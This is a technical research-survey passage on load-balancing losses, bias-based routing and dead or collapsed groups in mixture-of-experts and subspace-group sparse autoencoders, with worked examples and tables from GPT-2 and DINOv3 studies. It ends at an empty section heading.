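Load-balancing losses carry over to dictionaries that have a router, and both Switch SAEs and a later multi-expert SAE use such a loss. These losses suit subspace groups badly because they push towards equal use, although concepts occur at very different rates, and because they act on router probabilities, which a norm gate doesn't have. Keeping every group above a small minimum rate of use looks more promising, but the evidence for it comes from a single dictionary.

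### The standard loss and its gradient

Shazeer and colleagues (2017) balanced their experts by penalising the coefficient of variation. They added up each expert's router weights over a batch, and the penalty was the variance of these sums divided by the square of their mean. Most large routed models now use a later version from the Switch Transformer, a language model that sends each token to one expert. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes this version as still the dominant approach. For a batch of $B$ inputs and $N$ experts it is

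$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[i^*(x)=i], \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_x p_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of inputs that the router sends to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the expert's average probability.

If four experts each take a quarter of the inputs and have an average probability of 0.25, the loss is $4 \times 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 1$. If one expert takes every input with an average probability of 0.97, the loss is $4 \times 1 \times 0.97 = 3.88$. When $f_i$ and $P_i$ are equal, the loss is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation, so the two versions are closely related.

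A small change in the router's scores usually leaves every routing decision the same, so $f_i$ has no gradient and the whole gradient passes through $P_i$. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, work it out for the router's scores $q$. In the notation used here, the result is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bal}}}{\partial q_k(x)} = \frac{N}{B}\, p_k(x)\Big(f_k - \sum_i p_i(x) f_i\Big).$$

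The sum is the experts' average share, weighted by their probabilities for this input. Gradient descent lowers the score of any expert whose share is above that average and raises the scores of the rest. In the collapsed example, it raises the scores of all three idle experts, which the reconstruction loss could not do once the favoured expert's output had reached the right size. But the load-balancing gradient only reaches the router, so an idle expert's latents still get no gradient until the router sends that expert an input.

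The factor $p_k(x)$ makes the loss's gradient weakest when the collapse is most complete. If one of the four experts takes every input with probability $p$, the gradient on its score is $4p(1-p)/B$, which is $1/B$ at $p = 0.5$, $0.12/B$ at $p = 0.97$ and $0.004/B$ at $p = 0.999$. The loss therefore needs to be present from the start of training.

Once the shares are equal, the bracket is zero for every input, however confident the router is. The loss therefore encourages equal use across the batch without pushing the router toward uniform probabilities on individual inputs.

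The value of this loss is a poor measure of balance, however. If a router sends every input to the same one of four experts, with a probability of 0.26, the loss is 1.04, barely above the 1 that perfect balance gives. The loss can even fall below 1, although *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes equal shares and probabilities as the only minimum. Suppose one of two experts wins 60% of the inputs with a probability of 0.51, and the other wins 40% with a probability of 0.99. The average probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.69, and the loss is 0.92. Anyone who trains a dictionary with this loss should record the shares $f_i$ as well.

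### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

A newer method, which the language model DeepSeek-V3 popularised, changes the routing decision directly. It gives each expert a bias $u_i$, adds it to the expert's probability when the router makes its selection, and after each training step updates it by

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(r - L_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the number of inputs the expert received and $r$ is an equal share. The bias affects only the selection. The model still multiplies the expert's output by its original probability, and the bias receives no gradient.

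Hou and Yurtsever use control theory to explain why a bias works differently from the standard loss. With the loss, training settles where the balancing gradient cancels the gradient of the main task. If the task favours uneven use, some imbalance must remain, because without it the balancing gradient would be zero and could not cancel the task's gradient. A bias, however, keeps growing as long as its expert is underused. With their setting of $\eta = 0.001$, an idle expert with a probability of 0.01 would overtake a dominant one with 0.97 after about 480 steps, since the idle expert's bias rises while the dominant expert's falls.

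Another tested version takes steps proportional to the relative shortfall, so large imbalances get large corrections. The table shows results for language models with 64 experts per layer, after the training data switched from books to code.

| Balancing method | Excess load on the busiest expert | Experts with under 1% of an equal share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 608% | 16.3% | 3.30 |
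| Standard loss | 127% | 0.06% | 3.29 |
| Bias with fixed steps | 80% | 0% | 3.31 |
| Bias with proportional steps | 40% | 0% | 3.30 |

Without balancing, a sixth of the experts were almost unused, yet perplexity was no worse. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training an existing model on code, stronger balancing made perplexity on the model's earlier data worse, at 7.39 with the proportional bias compared with 7.21 with the standard loss. They suspect that the bias sent code to experts that specialised in other material, which overwrote what those experts had learned.

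No one seems to have tested this method on an expert dictionary, and a Switch SAE would need a change first because it multiplies the chosen expert's output by the router's probability. If the bias selected an expert with a probability of 0.01, the reconstruction would shrink to a hundredth of its size, and so would the gradient for the expert's latents. In a language model, a residual connection still carries the token past the layer, but a dictionary has no such connection. Replacing the probability with 1 would restore the scale but remove the gradient that trains the router.

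### What balancing does in Switch SAEs

Mudide and colleagues train their Switch SAEs on

$$L = L_{\mathrm{recon}} + \alpha\, d\, L_{\mathrm{bal}},$$

where $d$, the number of dimensions in an activation, is there because the reconstruction error is a sum over dimensions. They tried eleven values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 100, with 16 and 32 experts. The error was lowest at $\alpha = 3$ in both cases but did not depend strongly on the choice. They don't report how evenly the router used the experts. The router may have stayed balanced with almost no pressure, or the imbalance may have done little harm.

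They initialised the router's offset to the geometric median of a batch of activations. This may have helped, because it removes most of a large average that could otherwise favour one expert on every input. They used neither resampling nor an auxiliary reconstruction loss, so individual latents could still die inside an expert that the router used regularly.

"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" compares Switch SAEs with ordinary ones on 820 million tokens of GPT-2 activations. In the equal-compute comparison, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as an entire TopK SAE. Only one expert runs per input, so the additional latents add almost no compute. Switch SAEs with two, four or eight experts had lower error than TopK SAEs across the sparsity levels tested, and adding experts reduced it further. In a separate comparison across dictionary sizes, Switch SAEs often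 matched the error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

At equal width, where the experts shared 24,576 latents, the Switch SAEs were consistently worse than TopK SAEs but mostly better than two older designs. Mudide and colleagues report that Switch SAEs reduce compute by a factor of up to 128, but their formula gives a factor of 96 for 128 experts once the router's compute is included. The loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of activation. The table shows the explained variance at equal width for layer 8 of GPT-2, with eight experts and 64 active latents.

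| Activations | TopK SAE | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Attention outputs | 84.6% | 80.3% |
| Feed-forward outputs | 78.2% | 73.3% |

Ordinary SAEs also tend to have many dead latents when trained on attention outputs, so dead latents within the experts could explain part of the gap, but there are no counts to check this.

Mudide and colleagues attribute the poorer result at equal width to duplicate features. In Switch SAEs, 5–10% of latents had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another latent's, compared with practically none in TopK SAEs. A single expert has to reconstruct the whole activation, so a feature that occurs alongside many others needs a copy in several experts. Duplication increased with the number of experts and decreased with the number of active latents.

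The balancing loss could add to the duplication. If one natural cluster of activations makes up more than $1/N$ of the data, the loss pushes part of it to a second expert, which then has to learn the same features. Counting duplicates at different values of $\alpha$ would test this.

### Activating several experts at once

In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reduce duplication by activating several experts per input. Their Scale SAE picks the $e$ experts with the highest probabilities, ranks the latents of these experts together and keeps the $k$ largest. It then sums the experts' outputs, weighted by the experts' probabilities. A month feature and a language feature can therefore belong to different experts and still be active together. Scale SAE uses the same balancing loss as Switch SAEs.

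Their other change, feature scaling, exaggerates the differences between the latents of an expert. If $w_{ij}$ is the encoder direction of latent $j$ in expert $i$, and $\bar w_i$ is the expert's average encoder direction, the Scale SAE uses

$$\hat w_{ij} = \bar w_i + (1+\omega)(w_{ij} - \bar w_i),$$

where $\omega$ is learned and always became positive in training. The average direction gives every latent of an expert the same boost on a given input. When latents from several experts compete, an expert with a large boost can take most of the $k$ places. Amplifying the differences makes the boost matter less, which may be why scaling helped most when many experts were active. With 16 active experts, it lowered the error by 10.9% on average.

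Xu and colleagues report 99% fewer near-duplicate latents than in existing expert SAEs. With 16 active latents, feature scaling alone more than halved the share of near-duplicates. Reconstruction error was 37%, 42% and 43% lower than that of the next-best baseline with 32, 64 and 128 active latents, respectively. In their abstract they report 24%, and they don't explain the difference.

The baselines make the error figures hard to interpret. All models used the same compute, so the TopK SAE had 768 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions, while the Scale SAE had 24,576. The comparison shows the value of more latents for the same compute, but it doesn't show that the Scale SAE would beat a TopK SAE of equal width. The Switch SAE, with 32 experts of 768 latents each, did no better than the small TopK SAE. Mudide and colleagues found that the Switch SAE did better at equal compute,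 but each of their experts was 32 times as large.

Activating two experts instead of one in the Scale SAE brought most of the benefit, and activating more added little. Xu and colleagues also examined which experts were active on 1,500 past-tense verbs. The router spread the verbs evenly over the experts when only one was active at a time, but sent most of them to a few experts when several were active, which they take as a sign of specialisation. An even spread can therefore be a bad sign on a narrow set of inputs, although the balancing loss rewards it over a mixed batch.

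Feature scaling would not carry over to subspace groups in this form, because the axes inside such a group are arbitrary. Rotating them changes the average of the encoder directions, so the formula would stretch a different part of the same subspace.

### Why equal use is the wrong target for concepts

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of the balancing loss, preventing collapse and keeping the hardware evenly loaded when experts run on different machines. Using experts equally keeps the load even, but a model may need them to specialise unevenly. Large Switch SAEs could benefit from an even load, since Mudide and colleagues suggest putting each expert on its own processor. A group of three or six directions is far too small to justify its own processor, so balancing would serve only to prevent collapse.

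Suppose four concepts account for 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the inputs, and a dictionary has one group for each and activates one group per input. Equal use allows each group 25%. The first group has to give up 15% of the inputs and the second 5%, so 20% of all inputs go to a group for the wrong concept. In general, if the true shares are $\pi_i$, the fraction of misplaced inputs is at least

$$\sum_i \max\Big(\pi_i - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\Big).$$

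The problem grows with dictionary size. If 4,096 concepts followed Zipf's law, with the $n$th most common concept $1/n$ as frequent as the first, using all groups equally would misplace 64% of the inputs. The correct assignment would have a balancing loss of about 85, compared with 1.2 in the four-concept example and 1 for equal use. A weight $\alpha$ that is harmless with a few experts could therefore be far too strong with thousands of groups.

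Spare groups avoid the misplacement but cause splitting. With ten groups, the four concepts could occupy four, three, two and one groups respectively, and each group would get exactly 10% of the inputs. The balancing loss would be at its ideal value of 1, even though three of the four concepts were split across multiple groups.

Additive dictionaries have the same conflict. With 4,096 groups and 20 active per token, equal use would mean each group fires on 0.49% of tokens. A group for a feature present in 20% of tokens would then have to stay inactive on about 98% of the tokens that contain it, and a group for a feature present in 0.01% of tokens would have to fire about 49 times as often as the feature occurs.

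Hard limits on use don't solve this. Some routed models cap the number of inputs each expert handles and skip the excess. In the first example, a cap at the equal share would leave 20% of the inputs without a reconstruction, and a cap at 1.5 times that share would still leave out 2.5%.

The best measurements of the harm come from a simpler model than a dictionary. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) fits 16 experts to data generated from six clusters, each with its own linear relation between input and output. It penalises the difference between average expert use and equal use with a strength $\lambda$. It measures the effective number of experts the router uses as $1/\sum_i P_i^2$, which is six when six experts share the data equally. A run succeeds if the fitted distribution is very close to the true one.

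| Penalty strength | Effective experts, equal clusters | Effective experts, unequal clusters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 (true value 6) | 3.82 (true value 3.79) | 100% and 85% |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | unchanged |
| 0.4 or more | higher | higher | 25–45% |

Strong balancing did harm even when the clusters were equally common, because there were more experts than clusters. Mild balancing did not reduce the success rate, even though the router already used more experts than the data needed. After training without the penalty, Candocia and colleagues could remove all but about six experts with no loss of accuracy, whereas strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

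Their experts have learned mixing weights, like the components in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, and these weights settled close to the true frequencies without a balancing loss. But the unequal case provides little evidence about rare concepts, because its rarest cluster was expected to supply only 0.01 points out of the 10,000 used for training, so in practice there were five clusters.

Language models provide some evidence of the same conflict. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) steers different languages towards different experts, using training data in English, Korean, Urdu and Swahili. This lowered validation loss under ordinary balancing, but strong balancing suppressed the benefit.

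### A norm gate has no router probabilities

With a norm gate, the standard loss can use group $g$'s share of the active places as $f_g$, but it needs a substitute for $P_g$. One candidate is a softmax over the group norms, but its output depends heavily on their scale. If one of 4,096 groups has a norm of 5 and the rest have norms of 2.4, the softmax gives the group with the largest norm a probability of only 0.3%. The loss would then hardly change if that group were active on every input. A temperature could sharpen the softmax, but it would be another setting to tune.

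Each group's share of the squared norms avoids the temperature:

$$p_g(x) = \frac{\lVert z_g\rVert^2}{\sum_h \lVert z_h\rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bal}}}{\partial z_g(x)} = \frac{2G}{B}\,\frac{z_g}{\sum_h \lVert z_h\rVert^2}\Big(f_g - \sum_h p_h(x) f_h\Big).$$

The coordinates here are measured before the gate, so they are not zero for dead groups. For a dead group, $f_g = 0$ and the bracket is negative, so gradient descent increases its coordinates in proportion to their current size. The result doesn't depend on the choice of axes or the signs of the coordinates.

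A norm gate uses the same coordinates for selection and reconstruction, so a load-balancing loss would shrink the coordinates of every frequently used group and make its contribution too small. A router can lower an expert's score without changing the expert's latents. The loss would also enlarge dead groups whether or not they could reconstruct anything useful, while an auxiliary reconstruction loss enlarges a group only as far as that reduces the error. In the Grassmannian variant, individual groups can't grow, so the loss could only turn dead groups towards directions where the activations are large, which other groups probably cover already.

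Replacing $P$ may not be enough even in ordinary routed models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) studies routers that can give an expert a probability of exactly zero, which leaves that expert with no direct gradient from the balancing loss. In two models, replacing these probabilities with a softmax of the same scores in the balancing loss, but not in routing, did not make the load more even.

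Adding a bias $u_g$ to the norm avoids most of these problems, because it changes which groups are active but not their coordinates, and it needs no probabilities. The usual update would still aim for equal use, but the method doesn't require that target. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the difference between actual and desired loads is an unbiased gradient of a convex loss. Unequal targets would change only a linear term, so the loss would stay convex. However, setting those targets requires knowing how often each concept should occur, and researchers rarely know this for a language model's activations.

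### Weaker aims than equal use

The entropy-based loss in *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) may look like a weaker aim. The model replaces the single linear memory in a language-model layer with several components, and its balancing loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1 H(\bar p) + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_x H\big(p(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The first term rewards spreading the average use $\bar p$ over many components, and the second rewards a confident choice for each input. But the first term reaches its optimum when use is equal. If the correct shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%, their entropy is 1.28, compared with 1.39 for equal shares, so the loss still favours moving inputs to the wrong group. The second term would add little to a norm gate, which already makes definite choices.

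With four components and no balancing loss, more than 40% of the components that store information in this model fell below a tenth of an equal share, and perplexity was 36.8. Adding the loss lowered perplexity to 16.8. Lee and colleagues also trained a version in which the choice of component tends to persist from one token to the next. Its perplexity was 16.7 with or without the loss, so persistence seems to have prevented the collapse by itself. Neither approach appears to have been tried on a dictionary of activations.

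*Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) trained experts to reconstruct images, which makes its model closer to a dictionary. The loss penalised the squared distance from equal use of the experts and rewarded confident choices between them. On sketches from five categories, seven experts with learned routing reached a test error of about 15.7, compared with 16.6 for five experts assigned by category. But the categories were equal in size, with 70,000 sketches each, so pushing the experts towards equal use was unlikely to do harm.

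A minimum usage rate is a weaker aim. It helps groups that are nearly dead and leaves the others to follow the data. With a norm gate, the rule could be

$$K(x) = \text{the } k \text{ groups with the largest } \lVert z_g\rVert + u_g, \qquad u_g \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; u_g + \eta\,\frac{\rho_{\min} - \rho_g}{\rho_{\min}}\Big),$$

where $\rho_g$ is the group's recent firing rate and $\rho_{\min}$ is the minimum. The bias grows while the group is below the minimum and returns towards zero once it is above. The table applies different targets to the four concepts with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

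| Target, if fully enforced | Inputs kept from their own group | Tests on dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal use, by the standard loss | 20% | Switch SAE and Scale SAE, but no subspace groups |
| Equal use, by entropy or squared distance | 20% | none found |
| At most 1.5 times an equal share | 2.5% | none found |
| At least 15% per group | 5% | none found |
| At least 5% per group | 0% | a bias with a far lower minimum, in *bsf_071226* |

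The last row is the Qwen3-8B block dictionary described earlier, which set a minimum usage rate of one token in 10,000 and kept most of its blocks alive. It seems to be the only test of usage control on subspace groups.

A low minimum activation rate limits the possible damage. With 4,096 groups and 20 active per token, a minimum of 0.01% can take up at most 0.41 of the 20 places on an average token, even if every group needs the bias. A minimum of 0.1% could take up 4.1 places, about a fifth of the total. The rate also has to be averaged over many steps, because a group at the 0.01% minimum is active on average only about 0.4 times per batch of 4,096 tokens.

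A minimum does nothing about dominant groups. An upper limit could restrain them, but it would also suppress groups that should always be active.

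## What do the remedies cost in reconstruction, and when is a dead group harmless?

A dead group is harmless when the live groups already represent everything it could have learned. The remedies' effect on reconstruction is unknown, because no published experiment on group dictionaries seems to have measured it with and without a remedy. Group dictionaries usually reconstruct worse than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active coordinates. Dead groups may account for some of that gap, but the grouping itself probably accounts for more.

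### Three costs in one score

With a singular-value penalty and an auxiliary loss, the total training loss for a group dictionary is

$$L = \underbrace{\lVert r\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\sum_{g}\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_* + \alpha\,\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2, \qquad r = x-\hat x ,$$

where $\hat r$ is the inactive groups' attempt to reconstruct the residual and $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. Dalili and Mahdavi train on all three terms, while Fel and colleagues leave out the singular-value penalty. Published reconstruction scores depend only on the first term, but three separate costs can make them worse.

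The first is the grouping constraint. The gate accepts or rejects all $b$ coordinates of a group together, even if an input needs only one of them. To isolate the effect of this constraint, we could train a dictionary with $b = 1$ by the same recipe, with the same total number of decoder directions ($Gb$) and active coordinates ($kb$).

Dead and collapsed groups also waste capacity. Training healthy dictionaries of several sizes would show how the reconstruction error depends on the number of groups, $G$. We can then estimate how much the dead groups raise the error by comparing the error of a healthy dictionary at the full size with that of one that has only as many groups as stayed alive.

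Finally, a remedy adds a competing gradient, which can pull weights away from the values that reconstruct best. We could measure this by continuing training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the remedy and once without, and stopping before many more groups die.

### The matched comparison on GPT-2

The later version of Dalili and Mahdavi's paper compares dictionaries of equal size on GPT-2. Each has 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active coordinates, and was trained on 300 million tokens. The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 100% means GPT-2 predicts as well as with the original activation, and 0% means it predicts no better than with the activation set to zero.

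| | Groups of six | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 52.7% | 55.2% |

BatchTopK applies the top-$k$ rule to a whole batch instead of to each input. The groups fall short of a perfect score by three to four times as much as the ordinary SAEs do, but they have less absorption, a failure in which the unit for a concept stays inactive on some relevant inputs because other units have taken over its role.

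The groups also do better at member prediction, which tests whether a few coordinates can identify which member of a family a token names, such as which month. With six coordinates, one group reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary SAE. With up to 24 coordinates, the accuracies were 94.8% and 86.7%.

Only the subspace-aware SAEs used normalised inputs and a warm-up period in training. Either could affect reconstruction, so we can't attribute the whole gap of about one point to grouping.

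The abstract of the paper's first version was more favourable, stating that subspace-aware SAEs matched or exceeded standard ones with roughly half the training tokens. This was true on Mistral-7B, where the groups had a cross-entropy score of 95.1%, compared with 94.1% for a published SAE with more than three times as many active latents. It was not true on GPT-2, where the groups scored 97.0% and a published SAE scored 98.0%. In the same version, the groups also explained less variance than a TopK SAE trained on equal data (98.9% against 99.3%). The later matched runs confirm that the groups reconstruct GPT-2's activations less well.

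Matching runs by their number of active coordinates may not be the fairest comparison, because an ordinary SAE could activate fewer latents, losing some accuracy but reducing absorption. The next table instead pairs runs with nearly equal cross-entropy scores, using Dalili and Mahdavi's smaller dictionaries, which have 12,288 directions.

| Dictionary | Active coordinates | Cross-entropy score | Family absorption | Member prediction, six coordinates |
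|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups active | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| TopK SAE | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| 40 groups active | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK SAE | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |

In the first pair, the groups keep a large advantage. In the second, the difference in absorption is smaller than the variation between training seeds, and member prediction is nearly equal. The groups still lead in the second pair, 87.6% to 67.8%, if the predictor may use 24 coordinates. Grouping therefore has a benefit that a sparser ordinary SAE lacks, but this benefit shrinks as reconstruction improves.

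### Wider groups can help or hurt

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the group width while keeping 12,288 directions in total. The table gives the cross-entropy scores.

| Width, $b$ | 60 active coordinates | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TopK SAE) | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

Going from width two to width six lowers reconstruction quality by 0.3 to 0.9 points, with the largest drop when few coordinates are active. Going from width one to width two lowers it by about as much, although the width changes much less. That step also switches training recipes, so part of the drop may be unrelated to groups. Training a subspace-aware SAE of width one would show how much of the drop comes from the recipe.

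Fel and colleagues found the opposite trend on DINOv3. They trained 288 dictionaries with 4,096 to 32,768 groups ($G$), 8 to 64 active groups ($k$), and group widths ($b$) from 1 to 32. Reconstruction improved whenever they increased $G$, $k$ or $b$. The two results are compatible because the studies held different quantities fixed. Fel and colleagues fixed the number of groups, so widening them from one to six dimensions gave the dictionary six times as many directions and six times as many active coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi fixed both of those totals, so widening the groups reduced the number of groups and how many were active.

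### Counting bits instead of error

If reconstruction improves with every setting, it will always favour the largest dictionary. Fel and colleagues therefore asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. In the notation used so far, their description length is

$$L_\delta = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{active groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\sum_{j=1}^{b}\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)}_{\text{coordinates}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\nu_a}{\delta}\Big)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\frac{G\,b(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N}_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

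Here $p_g$ is the group's firing rate, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its coordinates along their principal axes when it is active, and $\nu_a$ are the variances of the residual. The last term spreads the dictionary's description length over the $N$ tokens that use it. The allowed error $\delta$ sets the precision, so details smaller than $\delta$ add almost nothing to the description length.

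$\delta$ was chosen by degrading DINOv3's activations and testing how well simple classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until explained variance fell below about 80%. Depth estimation required about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. Losing a point of explained variance well above these levels may therefore have no effect on the task.

Wider groups shorten the description of which directions are active and usually leave a smaller residual, but they also add coordinates to describe. At 80% explained variance, the Grassmannian variant did best with groups of two to four dimensions and the vanilla variant with one to three. In some settings, then, the best vanilla model had one-dimensional groups, which make it an ordinary SAE. The minima are shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the overall trend more than any particular width.

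The same trade-off appears in the GPT-2 results. With 40 of 2,048 groups active, naming the active groups takes about 280 bits. Naming 60 of 12,288 single latents, which gives a similar cross-entropy score, takes about 543 bits. But the groups have 240 coordinates to encode, compared with 60 for the single latents. The 263-bit saving disappears if each of the extra 180 coordinates takes more than about 1.5 bits. This estimate ignores the residual and the dictionary, but it suggests that groups of six may not give a shorter description on GPT-2.

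Dead groups still add to the description length. They add nothing to the coordinate term, because their firing rate is zero, but they are included in $G$, the number of groups to choose from. If half of 4,096 groups are dead and 20 are active, deleting the dead ones reduces the bits needed to identify the active groups from about 179 to 159 per activation. It also halves the dictionary term and leaves reconstruction unchanged. Some of Fel and colleagues' description lengths may include these unnecessary bits.

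### When the best solution leaves groups empty

Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem about a single feature shows most clearly that unused groups can be harmless. It assumes that the activations contain one feature and no noise, spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of $d_i \ge 2$ dimensions. Each group is wide enough to hold the feature ($b \ge d_i$), the gate keeps one group per input, and the penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda < t^2/d_i$. At every global optimum, a single group $g^*$ then receives almost all inputs, and

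$$D_{g^*}E_{g^*} = \Big(1-\frac{\lambda d_i}{2t^2}\Big)P, \qquad D_gE_g = 0 \ \text{ for all other groups},$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the feature's subspace.

The proof compares what each group pays in penalty with what it reconstructs. Write $M_g$ for the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs that go to group $g$, counting all other inputs as zero. With $W_g = D_gE_g$, the overlap between the group's reconstructions and its inputs satisfies

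$$\mathrm{tr}(W_gM_g) \le \lVert W_g\rVert_*\,\lVert M_g\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\lVert M_g\rVert_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M_g$. A group that receives everything has a largest eigenvalue of $t^2/d_i$. If two groups share the inputs, both have smaller ones, so each gets less reconstruction for the same penalty.

For points on a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, a single group has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Splitting the points between two groups, one for those closer to the horizontal axis and one for those closer to the vertical axis, raises the total to 0.33, even with optimal scales for both groups. When a single group represents the whole circle, the other groups can be empty without raising the total. A second live group would not reduce the error of 0.01, which arises because the penalty shrinks the reconstruction by 10%.

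Without the penalty, either one group or several can reconstruct the circle perfectly. Spare groups are still unnecessary, but leaving them empty no longer improves the objective.

### Why many features are a different case

The later version of the paper leaves data with many features outside the theorem's scope. The first version had pointed to a classical result, which guarantees that the right $k$ groups can be identified if

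$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between directions in different feature subspaces. For ten active groups, $\mu$ has to be below 0.053. In a GPT-2 dictionary with ten active groups, Dalili and Mahdavi measured the corresponding overlap between pairs of the 500 most active groups, and the median was 0.131. If the learned groups resemble the real features, even a typical pair overlaps too much for the guarantee. The result also assumes that the correct subspaces are known, so it can't tell us whether training should leave a group empty.

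When the data has several features, an empty group may mean that another group has merged two of them. For example, two circles might lie in perpendicular planes, with only one circle present in each input and one group active at a time. If the groups have at least four dimensions, one group can cover both circles. The objective then has exactly the same value as with a separate group for each circle, because the penalty sums the same four singular values either way. The empty group doesn't make reconstruction worse, but anyone interpreting the dictionary will find two features in one group.

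If the groups have only two dimensions, the same death leaves half of the variance unexplained, because the remaining group can represent only one circle. Whether a dead group matters therefore depends on whether the live groups have enough spare capacity to represent its feature.

The theorem also describes the best possible solution, while training may stop at a worse one. A group that died because it started too small looks the same as one that was never needed to fit the data. Deleting the group doesn't distinguish the two cases, because deleting a dead group never changes the reconstruction. A better test is to revive the group, continue training, and see whether the error falls by more than it does in an otherwise identical run without the revival.

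### What losing 10% or half of the groups might cost

Dalili and Mahdavi's smaller dictionaries provide a rough estimate of the effect of losing capacity. With 120 active coordinates, halving the number of groups from 4,096 to 2,048 lowered the cross-entropy score from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the shortfall from 100% grew from 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the shortfall follows a power law in the number of live groups, losing 10% of the groups would lower the score by about 0.03 points. Because the published scores are rounded, the estimated drop ranges from 0.01 to 0.04 points for losing 10% of the groups and from 0.1 to 0.3 points for losing half.

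These losses are small compared with the gap of about one point between groups and ordinary SAEs. But the smaller dictionary trained successfully from the start, while a dictionary that has lost half its groups may also have dominant or merged ones. The loss can vary widely even in simple cases. The table gives the share of variance lost if features are perpendicular and equally strong when present, and no live group takes over for a dead one.

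| Situation | 10% of groups dead | 50% dead |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups per feature, at least one of each pair survives | 0% | 0% |
| Two groups per feature, deaths at random | 1% | 25% |
| One group per feature, 4,096 features following Zipf's law, rarest lost | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| One group per feature, all equally common | 10% | 50% |

In the Zipf case, the dictionary loses half of its features but less than a tenth of the variance. A researcher who uses the dictionary to look for rare behaviour could find this far more damaging than they would expect from the reconstruction score.

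Adding groups may be an inefficient way to make up for dead ones. When Naihin and Stambler (2026) tripled the size of an ordinary SAE in *Size Doesn't Matter*, the share of dead latents rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew by only about 40%.

### When a remedy competes with reconstruction

How much an auxiliary loss can interfere depends on which weights its gradient reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the auxiliary loss has a weight of 1/32. It treats the residual as fixed, so its gradient reaches only the selected dead latents and a bias shared by all latents. The loss still affects live latents indirectly, because a change in the bias shifts every latent's score. Fel and colleagues' version can interfere more directly, because it also trains live groups.

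The auxiliary term can also become too large. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that when inactive latents kept their negative values, the auxiliary reconstruction was 7 to 14 times as large as the residual it was meant to match, and the auxiliary term dominated training. If the two vectors were roughly perpendicular, the auxiliary error would be about 50 to 200 times the reconstruction error. Even with a weight of 1/32, the auxiliary term would still be about 1.6 to 6 times the reconstruction error.

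Group coordinates are also signed, so the same could happen in a group dictionary. That paper used a leaky rectifier as the remedy, which keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. This would not suit groups because the signs of their coordinates are arbitrary. Scaling down the whole auxiliary reconstruction, as ghost gradients do, would avoid that problem.

A remedy need not make the dictionary worse overall. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, an auxiliary loss adapted to Matryoshka SAEs (dictionaries whose smaller subsets must also reconstruct the input) produced fewer dead latents and better SAEs. The recovered capacity evidently outweighed any interference. However, the experiment compared two auxiliary losses, and each latent had a single direction.

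### The experiment that would measure the cost

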